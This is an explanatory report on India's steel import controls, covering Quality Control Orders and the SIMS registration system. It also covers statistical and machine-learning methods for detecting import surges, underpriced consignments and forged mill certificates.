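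Yet much of the case that producers and the ministry make is about price. Health and safety was only one of the grounds the ministry gave the parliamentary committee for keeping 96 standards. Others included national security, unfair trade practices and support for small steel producers. About 2,356 small producers make 47 per cent of India's steel, according to the ministry, and 181 of them had closed or were running at less than a tenth of capacity. The ministry warned that cheap Chinese steel could flood the market if it suspended the orders on small producers' products.

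The law allows this, because the Bureau of Indian Standards Act lists the prevention of unfair trade practices among the grounds for a Quality Control Order. But a licence rule is a poor way to prevent them, since a licensed mill can still dump steel and an unlicensed mill is shut out even if it charges a fair price. Trade remedies deal with low prices more directly.

More than 100 small stainless steel producers made a similar argument when they asked the government in June 2026 to bring back the order, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Stainless Steel MSMEs Flag Import Surge, Seek Quality Control Order* (2026). Two of their associations wrote to the ministry that the suspension had "opened the door for a surge of low-priced imports from China". The part of the letter included in SteelOrbis' *Small and medium-scale Indian stainless steel producers seek reintroduction of mandatory QCO* (2026)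 also mentions jobs and investment, but not defective steel.

The firms that had asked the ministry to lift the order were also small, but they make products from stainless steel, while the small producers melt and roll it. A rule that raises the price of sheet helps the producers at the expense of the users, so "protecting small business" could justify keeping the order or lifting it. The ministry sided with the producers in November 2025, when it kept the stainless standards, and with the users five months later.

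Critics outside the industry think the orders do more harm than good as they stand. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank, called for a review in August 2026, arguing that compulsory certification raises costs, hurts small firms and makes goods more expensive, according to Business Standard's *GTRI calls for review of quality control orders to ease trade barriers* (2026). Any system that keeps out bad steel adds some cost, but without a failure rate it is hard to judge whether buyers get enough safety in return.

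Importers have complained most about delay. Anshul Mittal, a lawyer, listed their complaints in TaxGuru's *Evolving the Steel Import NOC Ecosystem*, written while the no-objection certificates were still in force. Importers had to resubmit the same test reports and mill certificates after the ministry merged two online systems. Officers applied the rules differently and sometimes rejected applications without explanation. Meanwhile, cargo sat at the port, and importers paid demurrage, a charge for leaving it there too long.

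To get a certificate, an importer had to show that no Indian mill could supply the grade, usually with "regret letters" from the mills saying they could not. These letters caused particular trouble because the mills were the importer's competitors and had little reason to reply. Some said they could make the steel in principle but did not commit to a quantity or a delivery date, which left the importer without the steel or the letter.

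At a meeting with about 20 company representatives, ministry officials replied that the letters limited certificates to cases of real need. They said no application had been waiting for more than 15 days, advised companies to allow time for approvals when planning purchases, and pointed to a new appeal function on SIMS. Mittal relied on a colleague's account of the meeting and works for a firm that advises importers, so this isn't a neutral record. The ministry conceded much of the case against the certificates when it abolished them a few months later.

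Some of the steel that importers want is hard to find in India at any price. The ministry told the Standing Committee on Coal, Mines and Steel that specialty and value-added grades made up more than a quarter of steel imports in 2024-25. The government has a scheme that pays companies to start making such steel. Companies committed to 14.3 million tonnes under the first two rounds and had produced 2.3 million by October 2025. The ministry said many of the plants were still under construction.

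For these grades, a licence rule can only protect mills that India has yet to build. The ministry seems to have accepted this, since it told the committee it had agreed to suspend orders on specialty steel where India had little or no capacity. But it suspended them for only a year, which is less time than it takes to build a steel plant. Short extensions also make planning difficult, because a foreign mill may not bother to apply for a licence it might soon not need, and an importer can't sign a long contract if the rule might come back.

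Companies can now take such problems to the ministry at open houses, which it has been holding about once a month. The Shipping Tribune announced one for 21 August 2026 in *Ministry of Steel to hold Open House on Steel Import Issues*, and another for 24 September. The 28 October meeting came about two weeks after the first reports of the AI plan. Its subjects were SIMS, the simplified SARAL SIMS registration and exemptions from the Quality Control Orders, according to Prokerala's *Govt to hold open house on steel import issues on Oct 28* (2026).

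Each company or association could send one person, by appointment, after describing its problem by e-mail in no more than 50 words. The ministry did not allow third parties to attend on a company's behalf. These rules keep the meetings short, but they may discourage small importers who leave their paperwork to consultants.

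## What does the government know about a steel shipment before it arrives?

For most consignments, the Ministry of Steel should know at least three days ahead what product is coming and how much of it, because importers have to enter these details in SIMS, the ministry's online register of steel imports. Customs gets a separate declaration, sometimes only a day before the ship arrives. In November 2025 the ministry reduced the detail it collects in advance, though the draft policy it published eleven months later depends on spotting import trends early.

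### One consignment, from order to port

Suppose a manufacturer in Chennai orders 500 tonnes of hot-rolled coil from a mill in Korea. The contract sets out the grade, thickness, price and delivery date. This contract is the earliest sign that the steel is coming, often by a month or more, but it is private, so no Indian official sees it.

When the mill ships the coil, the seller sends an invoice, the mill sends its test certificate, and the shipping line issues a bill of lading, which is its receipt for the cargo. The importer also needs proof of origin to claim the lower duty under India's trade agreement with Korea. The shipping line sends Indian customs a manifest, or list of the ship's cargo, but it usually describes the steel too briefly to identify its grade.

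A Ministry of Steel (2026) notice, in force since 20 February, requires the importer to register the coil on SIMS between 60 and 3 days before it is due. The minimum is two days for steel from Nepal, Bhutan and Sri Lanka, for some scrap, and for goods entering the domestic market from India's own export zones. A voyage from Korea takes two or three weeks, so the importer can register the coil well after it has sailed.

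Registration is automatic and needs no official's approval, according to the Department of Commerce. The importer receives a number that is valid for 75 days. An importer who registers as early as possible therefore has 15 days to spare if the ship is late.

The last record is the Bill of Entry, the importer's declaration to customs. Under the Customs Act, importers generally have to file it by the end of the day before the ship arrives, and can file it up to 30 days before the arrival. They include the SIMS number and its expiry date, as SMEStreet's *Why Steel Import Monitoring System is implemented* explains. Customs officers check the number before clearing the steel, according to the consultancy Patron Accounting (2026).

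| Record | Who makes it | When | What officials can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Buyer and seller | Often a month or more before arrival | Nothing, unless they ask for it later |
| Invoice, bill of lading and test certificate | Seller, shipping line and mill | Around loading | Price, grade and heat numbers, once the importer hands them over |
| SIMS registration | Importer | 60 to 3 days before arrival | Product, quantity and whatever else is on the form |
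| Manifest | Shipping line | Before arrival | Ship, weight and a brief description |
| Bill of Entry | Importer | Usually by the day before arrival | Tariff code, quantity, value, origin and duty |

All of these records come from companies involved in the sale or the shipping.

### How SIMS grew

The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT) created the legal basis for SIMS on 5 September 2019. Its *Amendment in import policy of Iron & Steel* (2019) changed the status of the listed products from "free" to "free subject to compulsory registration". The change applied from 1 November to 284 tariff lines, the eight-digit codes that identify products for customs.

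A year later DGFT extended the requirement to all iron and steel items, starting with Bills of Entry filed on 16 October 2020, according to Seair's *Import of all iron steel items need compulsory registration now under SIMS*. SIMS now covers steel products in three tariff chapters: 72 (iron and steel), 73 (articles made from them, such as pipes and screws) and 86 (railway equipment). The Ministry of Steel's *List of FAQs that could be relevant for a SIMS portal 2.0* puts the total at more than 542 tariff lines.

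The steel minister launched SIMS 2.0 in July 2024, mainly adding links to other government databases. The launch statement, published in India Seatrade News' *Ministry of Steel launches ‘Steel Import Monitoring System’ 2.0 portal*, gives one example of how the links could be used. If an importer declared a source that BIS had not licensed, the ministry would be able "to not recommend its import". The ministry could make this check without AI, using only an accurate list of licences.

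The Ministry of Steel has changed the required notice several times. In 2019 importers had to register at least 15 days before arrival. The guide to SIMS 2.0 allows as little as two hours. *Modification in the requirement of the advance registration period in SIMS* (2025) set a minimum of seven days from 20 June 2025. In August the ministry began to vary the minimum by country, with four days for the United Arab Emirates and Oman, according to its *Government revised the advance registration period to apply for registration* (2025). The present three-day rule followed in February.

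These changes can distort the figures that an AI system would learn from. If every importer had been registering on the day of arrival, a seven-day minimum would have brought a week's registrations forward and raised the total for the month it took effect by nearly a quarter, even if no more steel was being shipped.

### From 56 fields to 20

The sample form in the Ministry of Steel's *Steel Import Monitoring System (SIMS)* (2019) has 31 fields, four of which the portal filled in automatically. Importers originally gave the names, addresses and countries of the exporter and the manufacturer, the country of origin, both ports and the expected dates. They also described the steel by tariff code, Indian Standard, physical and chemical properties, end use, quantity and value.

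In the ministry's worked example, an exporter in Hanoi ships 6,015 tonnes of steel from Saigon to Chennai, and the manufacturer is in Tokyo. An analyst looking for circumvention would want a record of these locations, since steel made in one country and sold from another warrants a closer check. The analyst could also divide the shipment's value by its quantity to get a price of about $550 a tonne, then compare that with the prices of other shipments of the same product.

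The example also contradicts itself. The tariff code is for steel "not in coils", but the technical description begins with "HR Coils" (hot-rolled coils). The Indian Standard selected, IS 6240, is for gas-cylinder steel, but the stated end use is supporting structures for pilings. The shipment is imaginary, but if the ministry's own staff could fill in the form this way, importers probably did too. Software could easily catch such mismatches, but it would be harder to distinguish attempts to avoid a rule from clerical errors.

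By 2025 the form had grown to 56 fields. On 21 November the ministry cut it to 20, fewer than in 2019, to simplify registration and improve "ease of doing business", according to the press release reproduced by A2Z Taxcorp. The release does not list the dropped fields. The passage on SIMS in the Ministry of Steel's *Annual Report 2025-26* mentions only a substantial reduction.

According to *Steel Import Monitoring System Registration*, a page by the consultancy Professional Utilities, importers declare whether they are users or traders, the product's category, grade and quantity, and whether a Quality Control Order applies. They also provide BIS and mill test certificates where relevant. But the page gives the old 15-day minimum for registration, so its list of requirements may also be out of date.

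How the shorter form affects early detection depends on which 20 fields were kept. To track import surges, officials need little more than the product code, country, quantity, value and expected date. To check a licence, they also need the factory, grade and standard. All of these would fit in a 20-field form.

Some of the old questions produced poor data, and losing the one about domestic availability would do little damage. Importers had to state whether a similar grade was available in India, and the ministry told those who did not know to ask around the industry. In June 2024 importers answered "yes" for 57 per cent of registrations by value. The ministry reported this total under the heading "Imports despite domestic availability", though it was based on the importers' own enquiries.

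Losing details about where the steel was melted would matter more. The 2019 guide defined the manufacturer as the company that added the most value, which might be a factory that had rolled or coated someone else's steel. The ministry's June 2025 rule on input steel, enforced through SIMS, meant that the mill that made the input steel also mattered. If the shorter form leaves that mill out, officials would have to find it in the paperwork after the steel arrives.

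### SARAL SIMS

On the same day, the ministry introduced a second, much simpler form of registration called SARAL SIMS ("saral" is Hindi for "simple"). According to the Ministry of Steel's *FAQs*, an importer declares only the total quantity it intends to import during the fiscal year, pays 750 rupees and receives one number to enter on every Bill of Entry.

Two groups can use it. The first is importers of consignments of up to 10 tonnes, with an annual limit of 1,000 tonnes per importer. The second is companies that import steel to make goods for export, under schemes that generally exempt them from customs duty. Their consignments can be any size, but they must use regular SIMS for steel they import for the home market.

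Importers have until 30 April after the fiscal year ends to file the details of what they actually bought. A consignment that arrived on 1 April 2026 might therefore not appear in a return until almost 13 months later, when the return is useful only as a record of past imports. Importers have a reason to file, because they can't get the next year's number until they do.

The Chennai manufacturer's 500 tonnes of coil would not qualify as a single consignment. Splitting the order into 50 lots of 10 tonnes would meet the limits, but a single hot-rolled coil often weighs more than that. Sheet, fasteners and kitchenware are easier to divide. If 100 importers each used the full allowance, they would bring in 100,000 tonnes a year. That is equal to 1.5 per cent of India's finished steel imports in 2025-26, but nearly half the tonnage of stainless flat products it bought from China that year.

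Customs still records the tariff code, weight, value and origin of each of these consignments, so a surge under SARAL SIMS would show up in customs data when the steel arrived. But the ministry loses a few days' advance notice. That hardly matters for a trend that builds over several months, but it matters more for a suspicious shipment, because inspectors need time to decide which containers to open.

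The change also creates a break in the SIMS figures. Small and export-linked imports, which used to be listed individually, disappeared from the regular register after November 2025. Software trained on the older records would treat their absence as a fall in imports.

The ministry had just agreed to collect less information before arrival. Small manufacturers were registering every consignment separately, and government sources quoted in SteelOrbis' *India's steel ministry likely to relax steel import monitoring system* (2025) wanted to lighten that burden. But the same article reported that the government had set up SIMS to improve the traceability of steel grades, and traceability is one of the four elements of import control in the draft policy. The ministry now wants more traceability, despite having agreed to collect less of the information that supports it before the steel arrives.

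### Which databases are linked

SIMS is most closely linked to DGFT and BIS. The portal fills in an importer's branch details from DGFT's register of companies. It also applies rules to individual BIS licences. The Ministry of Steel, for example, described the licences it excused from the input rule in 2025 as exempted "in the SIMS portal".

Officials can use the shared registration number to match a SIMS entry to a Bill of Entry. At the launch of SIMS 2.0, the ministry said the system's data would help customs with risk analysis, but it did not say whether customs would receive the full registration or only confirmation that the number was valid.

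Professional Utilities says information also flows in the other direction, with importers adding the Bill of Entry number to SIMS within 15 days of registering. That deadline can't be right for everyone, since a company that registers 60 days before its shipment arrives isn't yet allowed to file a Bill of Entry 15 days later. If importers supply the number, the ministry could compare what they planned to import with what arrived, though an automatic feed from customs would be more reliable.

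Neither the launch statement nor the annual report's passage on SIMS mentions a link with DGTR, which investigates dumping and import surges. DGTR generally works from customs-based records of individual transactions, which show what entered the country. A company can register steel on SIMS and then cancel the order, so registrations would be weak evidence in a trade case. DGTR could still use them to decide which products to watch.

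### What the SIMS reports show

The Ministry of Steel has published monthly reports based on SIMS, and one includes a jump in registrations that would be a good test for any detection system. The *Report on import registrations till June 2024* (2024) shows that importers registered steel worth $2,320 million in June 2024, 12 per cent more than in May. The biggest increase was in sanitary ware from China, such as steel sinks, which rose from $3.46 million in May to $260.29 million in June. The ministry did not explain the increase.

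That one product accounted for the entire increase in the national total. It also accounted for the increase in registrations from China, which rose by 31 per cent overall but fell by 14 per cent excluding sanitary ware.

The jump was most likely a mistake. If an importer had entered a value in rupees where the form required dollars, sinks worth about $3.1 million would have accounted for the whole jump at the exchange rate of the time. The same error carried through the rest of the report, inflating the figures for household use and for products available in India. An AI system would certainly flag such a jump, as would anyone who looked at the list, but someone would then have to call the importer.

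Another, less obvious weakness of the report is that importers registered $979 million of steel, or 42 per cent of the total, under tariff codes labelled "Others", which cover whatever the more specific codes leave out. Nearly half of that steel was scrap, but in the rest, a surge in one narrow product could easily go unnoticed among unrelated goods.

By the following year, the ministry was screening for data-entry errors. The Ministry of Steel's *Report on import registrations during June 2025* (2025) states that it used "methods" to "identify and adjust outliers" caused by these errors, but does not describe the methods. This is the only analytical processing the report mentions, and its purpose is the opposite of the one in the draft policy. Adjusting outliers could also remove the first sign of a real surge, so the AI system would need the original entries, with a note of what the ministry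 had changed and why.

The June 2025 report breaks registrations down by country, product, port, quality, end use and whether a BIS licence was available, so the ministry could count licensed and unlicensed steel before it arrived. However, the ministry warned that it had not independently verified the data. In the 2025-26 annual report, the ministry expected SIMS to help it "counter surge in steel imports", but the passage gives no example of a surge that SIMS had helped detect.

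### Who may see the data

The government intended SIMS to give advance information to Indian steelmakers as well as officials. Under the 2019 guide, data was to be published every week. The Ministry of Steel's *Data from Steel Import Management System* lists spreadsheets going back to 22 October 2019, and many of those from 2024 cover about two weeks each. They are typically 2 to 3 megabytes, large enough to hold thousands of entries. In the ministry's July 2025 listing, the latest spreadsheet was for January, although monthly reports had continued.

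The guide to SIMS 2.0 is stricter, stating that data on the portal "shall only be accessed by the government". It cites no law and does not specify which departments count as the government. Even the June 2025 report, which the ministry put on its website, is marked "not for public distribution".

Customs data have firmer protection. Under section 135AA of the Customs Act, added in 2022, anyone who publishes an importer's details, or the declared value, quantity or classification of its goods, can face up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 50,000 rupees, or both. The section exempts publication by the central government. It covers declarations under the Customs Act, so it may not protect SIMS registrations, which importers make under foreign trade law. DGTR has separate rules for confidential evidence in its investigations.

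Importers have good reason to care who sees their registrations, which can reveal a company's supplier and the price it pays, weeks before the steel arrives. The Ministry of Steel also oversees the Steel Authority of India, a 65 per cent government-owned steelmaker that competes with imports. If the ministry hired an outside firm to build its AI system, that firm would probably need the registrations too, and the promise of government-only access would have to change or come with strict conditions.

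## How can software pick out suspicious shipments and import surges?

Software that checks trade records mostly works by flagging imports that differ too much from some measure of normal, which statisticians call anomaly detection. It finds surges by comparing imports with past tonnage, and false prices by comparing them with what other importers pay. If customs has kept its inspection results, software can also learn which kinds of shipment tended to fail.

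### Import surges

The usual first test is a z-score, which measures how far a month's imports are from the average, relative to how much they normally vary. If x is the month's imports, then

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

In the Ministry of Steel's monthly figures for 2025-26, finished steel imports average 543,500 tonnes, with a standard deviation of about 100,000. Imports in July 2026 were 702,000 tonnes, about 1.6 standard deviations above that average (a z-score of about 1.6). Analysts often wait for a score of 2 or 3 before raising an alert. If monthly imports followed a bell curve, the score would exceed 2 by chance about once in 44 months, and 3 about once in 740.

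| Month of 2026 | Imports (thousand tonnes) | z-score | Change from same month of 2025 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 679 | 1.4 | +31% | 0.9 |
| May | 689 | 1.5 | +63% | 1.8 |
| June | 696 | 1.5 | +58% | 2.8 |
| July | 702 | 1.6 | +10% | 3.9 |

Each of these four months was higher than at least eleven of the twelve months of 2025-26. None would set off an alert by itself, but four in a row are much less likely to be chance.

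Changepoint methods detect this kind of lasting shift. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum, produces the running total in the table's last column. Each month the analyst adds the z-score minus an allowance, here 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. One slightly high month soon stops affecting the total, but several in a row push it up. Analysts commonly set the alert at 4 or 5. The total rose from zero in March to 3.9 by July. It passed 5 in August if imports that month were about 720,000 tonnes, as Business Standard's figures imply. The ministry would then have had an alert when the August figures came in, about five months after the rise began. Weekly totals might have given an earlier warning.

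The result depends heavily on the baseline, because an earlier surge in the baseline can hide a new one. India imported 944,000 tonnes in January 2025, far more than in any later month in the table. If an analyst used calendar year 2025 as the baseline, that month would help raise the standard deviation to about 151,000 tonnes, and July 2026 would score only 0.8.

A baseline should also account for the season. Construction slows in the monsoon, for example, so July imports should be compared with those of earlier Julys. One earlier year isn't enough, as the table shows. Imports in May and July 2026 were almost equal, but May's were 63 per cent above the year before and July's only 10 per cent, because May 2025 had been unusually low. Estimating a seasonal pattern would take several years of data, but India's duties and quality rules have changed often over that time.

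To account for more causes, an analyst can forecast imports from how they usually respond to demand, exchange rates and the gap between Indian and foreign prices, then flag months that fall outside the expected range. Even a crude comparison with demand alone is useful. India used about 2 per cent more steel per month in April to July 2026 than its 2025-26 average, but its monthly imports were 27 per cent higher. Growth in total demand therefore explains little of the rise, though demand for particular grades might explain more.

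To find surges in narrow products, the ministry would have to run these tests on each of the more than 542 tariff lines that SIMS covers. With an alert threshold of 2 standard deviations, chance alone would produce about 12 false alerts a month, even if imports on every line followed a bell curve. Real imports of a narrow product are much more irregular, so there would probably be more false alerts. Raising the threshold to 3 or ignoring products with very small tonnages would reduce them but delay some real alerts.

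### Shifts after a duty

Analysts can look for circumvention by comparing imports by country and product code before and after a duty takes effect. Suppose India puts a duty on coated sheet from country A, and monthly imports from A fall from 20,000 tonnes to 4,000 while imports from country B rise from 1,000 tonnes to 15,000. B has replaced most of the lost imports from A, which could mean that exporters are sending A's steel through B or that Indian buyers have switched to steel made in B.

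The exporters' statistics can help tell the two apart. If B's mills can make only 2,000 tonnes of this sheet a month, and B began buying an extra 13,000 tonnes from A just after the duty started, much of the steel reaching India from B was probably made in A. If B had recently opened a large coating plant, honest switching would be the better explanation.

Analysts can also compare two countries' records of the same trade, a method called mirror analysis. India might record 15,000 tonnes arriving from country B while B records only 3,000 leaving for India. Some gaps have innocent causes. For example, steel that leaves in March may arrive in April, and the two countries may use different codes or have different rules for recording goods that pass through a port. Tonnes are easier to compare than dollars because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not.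 Governments also rarely have the other country's record of each sale, so the comparison is better for identifying suspicious trade routes than suspicious importers.

Product codes need a similar check. Suppose imports of a family of flat products stay at 30,000 tonnes a month, but the share declared under a code the duty doesn't cover jumps from 5 to 40 per cent when the duty begins. Mills may be altering the steel slightly to avoid the duty, or importers may be relabelling it. If the same mills' sales to countries without the duty changed in the same way, a change in demand is the more likely cause.

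### Prices that do not fit

For a single consignment, price is often the best clue in the paperwork. Software divides the declared value by the weight to get a unit value, then compares it with the unit values of other consignments under the same product code. If nine importers declare the same kind of coil at 300, 540, 550, 555, 560, 565, 570, 580 and 590 dollars a tonne, the consignment at 300 dollars stands out.

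An ordinary z-score works badly here because the 300-dollar coil lowers the mean to 534 dollars and raises the standard deviation to 89, so the coil's own score is only −2.6. In a group of nine, no price can score beyond 2.67 in either direction, so an alert set at 3 would never go off.

The median (the middle value) is much harder to distort. Here it is 560 dollars. The analyst next finds how far each price is from 560 and takes the median of those distances, which is 10 dollars. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The score is then

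robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable with an ordinary z-score when prices follow a bell curve. The 300-dollar coil now scores −17.5, outside the usual cut-off of ±3.5, and the 590-dollar coil scores 2.0 and passes.

Price can occasionally indicate quality. A tonne of grade 304 stainless steel contains about 80 kilograms of nickel. If nickel cost 15,000 dollars a tonne, that nickel alone would be worth 1,200 dollars, so a declared price of 1,000 dollars for a tonne of the steel would suggest that it was a cheaper grade or that the importer had understated its value. In ordinary carbon steel, the ingredients that make a coil fail cost too little to affect the price much.

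Many unusual prices have innocent explanations. The importer may have signed the contract before prices rose, or entered the wrong weight. The tariff code may also cover several grades, which is a serious problem in steel because importers register so much of it under catch-all codes. Comparing prices within the same grade and thickness would help, if the registration form still records those details.

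Recent studies have used similar methods on other goods. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied a combination of them to 100,000 trade records and flagged 1,351 shipments for unusual prices per kilogram and 1,288 for priority review. These flags are statistical, so the counts don't measure how many shipments were illegal.

Bin Ramli's (2025) study of plastic scrap, *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, looked for products whose volumes rose as their unit prices fell, a sign that traders might be declaring cheap scrap as something better. The study's model flagged high-risk segments of the trade with 93.75 per cent accuracy. Each segment contains many shipments, so inspectors would still have to find the bad shipments within it. The same pattern would be worth looking for in stainless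 sheet that importers declare as grade 304.

In *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025), price also mattered more than volume. The strongest predictors of an anomaly were the unit value and its deviation from the normal price. This helps detect false invoices, but an importer who pays an ordinary price for sub-standard steel would look normal.

Another approach is to look for invented numbers. In many large sets of figures, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The share that begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A trader who makes up values may use too many high first digits. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) also tests later digits, to catch traders who know the law and make their first digits fit it. In an EU country, these tests flagged suspicious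 traders whose first digits looked normal.

The method would suit few specialised steel importers. Barabesi and colleagues recommend it when a trader deals in at least one different product for every five transactions. A firm with 200 consignments would need about 40 products, but many steel importers repeatedly buy the same few.

### Learning from past inspections

In supervised learning, developers give the software past declarations along with what inspectors found, and it learns which combinations of details went with fraud. Nigeria's records are unusually good for this because its customs officers inspected nearly every import. In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) used 1.93 million Nigerian declarations from 2013 to 2017. They trained their model on the earlier years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24 per cent were fraudulent.

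The model, also called DATE, begins with 100 small decision trees. Each tree checks a declaration against up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kilograms, and the answers form a rule. A neural network then weights each rule according to the importer and product code, and estimates the probability of fraud and the extra revenue an inspection would bring in. Officers can work down a ranking based on these estimates, inspecting as many shipments as they have time for.

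The table shows what percentage of the selected shipments were fraudulent, depending on how many officers inspected.

| Method | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value first | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Importers with the worst record first | 11.4 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Isolation forest (anomaly detection) | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Decision trees alone | 90.0 | 32.2 | 17.6 |
| DATE | 92.7 | 38.8 | 20.2 |

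An isolation forest repeatedly splits the records at random and flags those that end up alone after only a few splits. It finds unusual shipments without training on known fraud cases, but most unusual shipments were not fraudulent. In the top 1 per cent, it did about two and a half times as well as picking at random, while DATE did about 41 times as well. The neural network added fairly little to the decision trees at this level, so most of the improvement came from using inspection results.

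That is discouraging for India's plan, at least at first, because DATE was trained on data containing about 64,000 confirmed frauds. If 5 per cent of steel consignments were sub-standard, random tests of 400 would find only 20 failures, far too few to train a similar model.

By inspecting the top 5 per cent of shipments, officers would have caught 86 per cent of the fraud. Inspecting the next 5 per cent would have meant opening another 13,800 shipments to find about 240 more frauds, a lower rate than they would get by picking at random from all the imports.

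The fraud in these records was mainly about tax. The World Customs Organization (WCO) offered DATE to its members for estimating the risk that an importer had undervalued goods. False values affect the prices and taxes that the model uses as inputs, but weak steel may not affect either.

The Nigerian data also had a flaw, which Kim and colleagues disclosed. For fraudulent shipments, the customs system supplied values that officers had already corrected, so the model may have partly learned to recognise corrections. The researchers cut those values by 40 per cent to imitate the original declarations, and the model still scored 92.8 per cent in the top 1 per cent. But they cut prices and taxes by the same proportion, so the ratio between them, which the model uses, did not change. The true score may therefore be lower.

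Simple rules can be hard to beat when the records contain few useful clues. Li (2026), in *When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?*, tested models that ranked shipments by expected delay and value, assuming a manager could review only a tenth of them. In one dataset, this ranking did 10.1 percentage points better than reviewing the most valuable shipments first, but in two others it did 5.5 and 4.9 points worse. The model did well only where the length of delays was at all predictable. The study covered late deliveries, not fraud, but the ministry could run the same test before paying for a complicated system.

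### Blind spots

Few countries inspect every shipment, and software that learns only from inspected ones can make serious mistakes. Suppose two mills each send India 100 consignments. Inspectors test 50 from the first mill and find 5 bad ones. They test none from the second, though 20 of its consignments are bad. If developers treat untested steel as good, the software will rate the second mill as safer, and inspectors who follow its ratings will keep ignoring that mill.

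Barabesi and colleagues argue that supervised learning is difficult in customs because confirmed violations are rare, many uninspected shipments may also be illegal, and court judgments can arrive so late that traders have already changed their methods. They prefer formal tests for outliers, which don't need inspection results. The Nigerian figures show how much accuracy methods can lose without those results, so the choice between the two approaches depends largely on how many reliable inspection results a country has.

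One remedy is to inspect some shipments at random. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested this with data from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports. This let the researchers reveal only the results that officers would have seen by following the model. In the simulation, officers soon cut inspections to 10 per cent of imports, and the model learned from the new results each week.

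In the country the researchers call T, officers who inspected only the shipments DATE ranked highest collected 16 per cent of the extra revenue that perfect choices would have brought in. When they used a tenth of their inspections for random checks, they collected 57 per cent. Trade in T was changing fast. For one group of products, another country had replaced the main supplier of 2015 by 2017, and the model had too little data on the new trade to assess it. In the other two countries, random checks made little difference, raising the share from 60 to 62 per cent in one and from 83 to 84 per cent in the other.

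Computer scientists call such changes concept drift. In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated customs inspections in four countries, using a simpler model based on decision trees. The best share of inspections to choose at random was 20 per cent in one country, 10 per cent in country T and zero in the other two. By the last six months of country T's data, the model without random inspections did no better than choosing every shipment at random.

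The model without random checks was weakest on new importers. In T, it collected only 1.1 per cent of the available revenue from them, compared with 13.2 per cent for a version that adjusted its share of random checks as trade changed. A dishonest steel trader could exploit this weakness by registering a new company.

The patterns in India's steel import data would probably change over time too. The ministry has repeatedly changed which steel needs a licence and what importers must enter in SIMS, and each change affects both the records and the trade itself. Importers can also learn what triggers an alert and avoid it, but they can't predict which shipments will be checked at random.

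Random checks can target some shipments more often than others. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, recommends choosing the riskiest cases most often, but not always, and giving even the safest some chance of selection. Analysts can then correct for the uneven sample. For example, if inspectors test one in 100 low-risk steel consignments and one fails, it represents roughly 100 failures in that group. If they test none, they can't estimate the number.

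Countries can also share general patterns of fraud while keeping their own trade records private, through a system described in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*. In tests on more than 8 million declarations, the system improved detection by up to 2 to 11 times for participating countries. Such sharing might help India find false invoices, but finding defective steel would require partners that keep good laboratory records.

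### Language models and trade documents

Most of the methods so far work on numbers and codes. Language models can also read product descriptions, invoices and certificates. A model could read a description, work out the correct tariff code and compare it with the one the importer declared. That could help catch steel that an importer has described as something else to avoid a duty or a licence.

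*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns tariff codes to products in fixed steps. The team that built it included Chinese customs officials. The system lists the product's material, form and use, then finds about 40 possible tariff headings. It narrows these to ten and, after reading the legal notes, to three. Finally, it picks a six-digit code and quotes the notes that support it, so an officer can check the reasoning.

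On 632 products from an online marketplace, the system's first choice matched the reference code 64.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then reviewed the 226 mismatches. The system's code was better supported in 96 of them and the reference code in 34. Another 13 had faulty data, and in 83 cases experts could reasonably disagree. If the 96 and the 13 do not count as errors, the score rises to about 81 per cent.

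Even with 81 per cent accuracy, a system that flagged every mismatch would flag about 19 of every 100 correctly declared products. India uses eight-digit codes, which are harder to predict. On US customs rulings, the model in *ATLAS* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got 57.5 per cent of codes right to six digits but only 40 per cent to all ten. Newer models would probably do better, but the code for a flat steel product can depend on its width, thickness, coating and alloy content, which no model can work out from an invoice that lists only "steel coil".

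Software can also check documents against one another. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on letters of credit in *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*. Under a letter of credit, a bank pays an exporter only if the shipping papers meet set conditions. A language model turned each condition into a precise check, and ordinary software applied the checks to human-verified details from the bill of lading and invoice.

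In 345 real cases, the system found 39 of the 86 unmet conditions. It wrongly rejected 132 of the 281 sets of papers that were in order and accepted 16 of the 64 that were not. It made the right decision 57 per cent of the time. Approving every set would have been right 81 per cent of the time, but would have missed all 64 faulty ones.

The bank's records were confidential, so the researchers used a small model that could run on their own computers. A larger one would probably read the conditions better. But even when they replaced the model's checks with ones written by people, the software found only 49 of the 86 problems, because its rules for comparing text were too crude. Steel licences may be an easier case, since a licence number can be matched exactly against the BIS register for that factory and grade.

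### Certificates and metal

Software can check the figures on a mill test certificate against the standard. If the certificate for the imaginary E250 plate were accurate, software could calculate the plate's carbon equivalent as 0.46 per cent and flag it at once for exceeding the limit of 0.42 per cent.

But if a trader changed the manganese figure from 1.45 to 1.15 per cent, the carbon equivalent would come out at 0.41, and the plate would pass. Any program that sees only the paperwork, however good, must give the same score to two consignments with identical paperwork, even if only one is sound.

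Software could still catch some forgeries by comparing certificates across importers. A steel furnace makes perhaps 200 tonnes in each batch, or heat. If several importers present certificates with the same heat number for a total of 900 tonnes, someone has probably reused a genuine certificate. A single importer or port officer would be unlikely to notice, but a search of a national database could reveal it. The ministry would need the heat numbers in searchable form, so scanned certificates would first have to go through text-recognition software.

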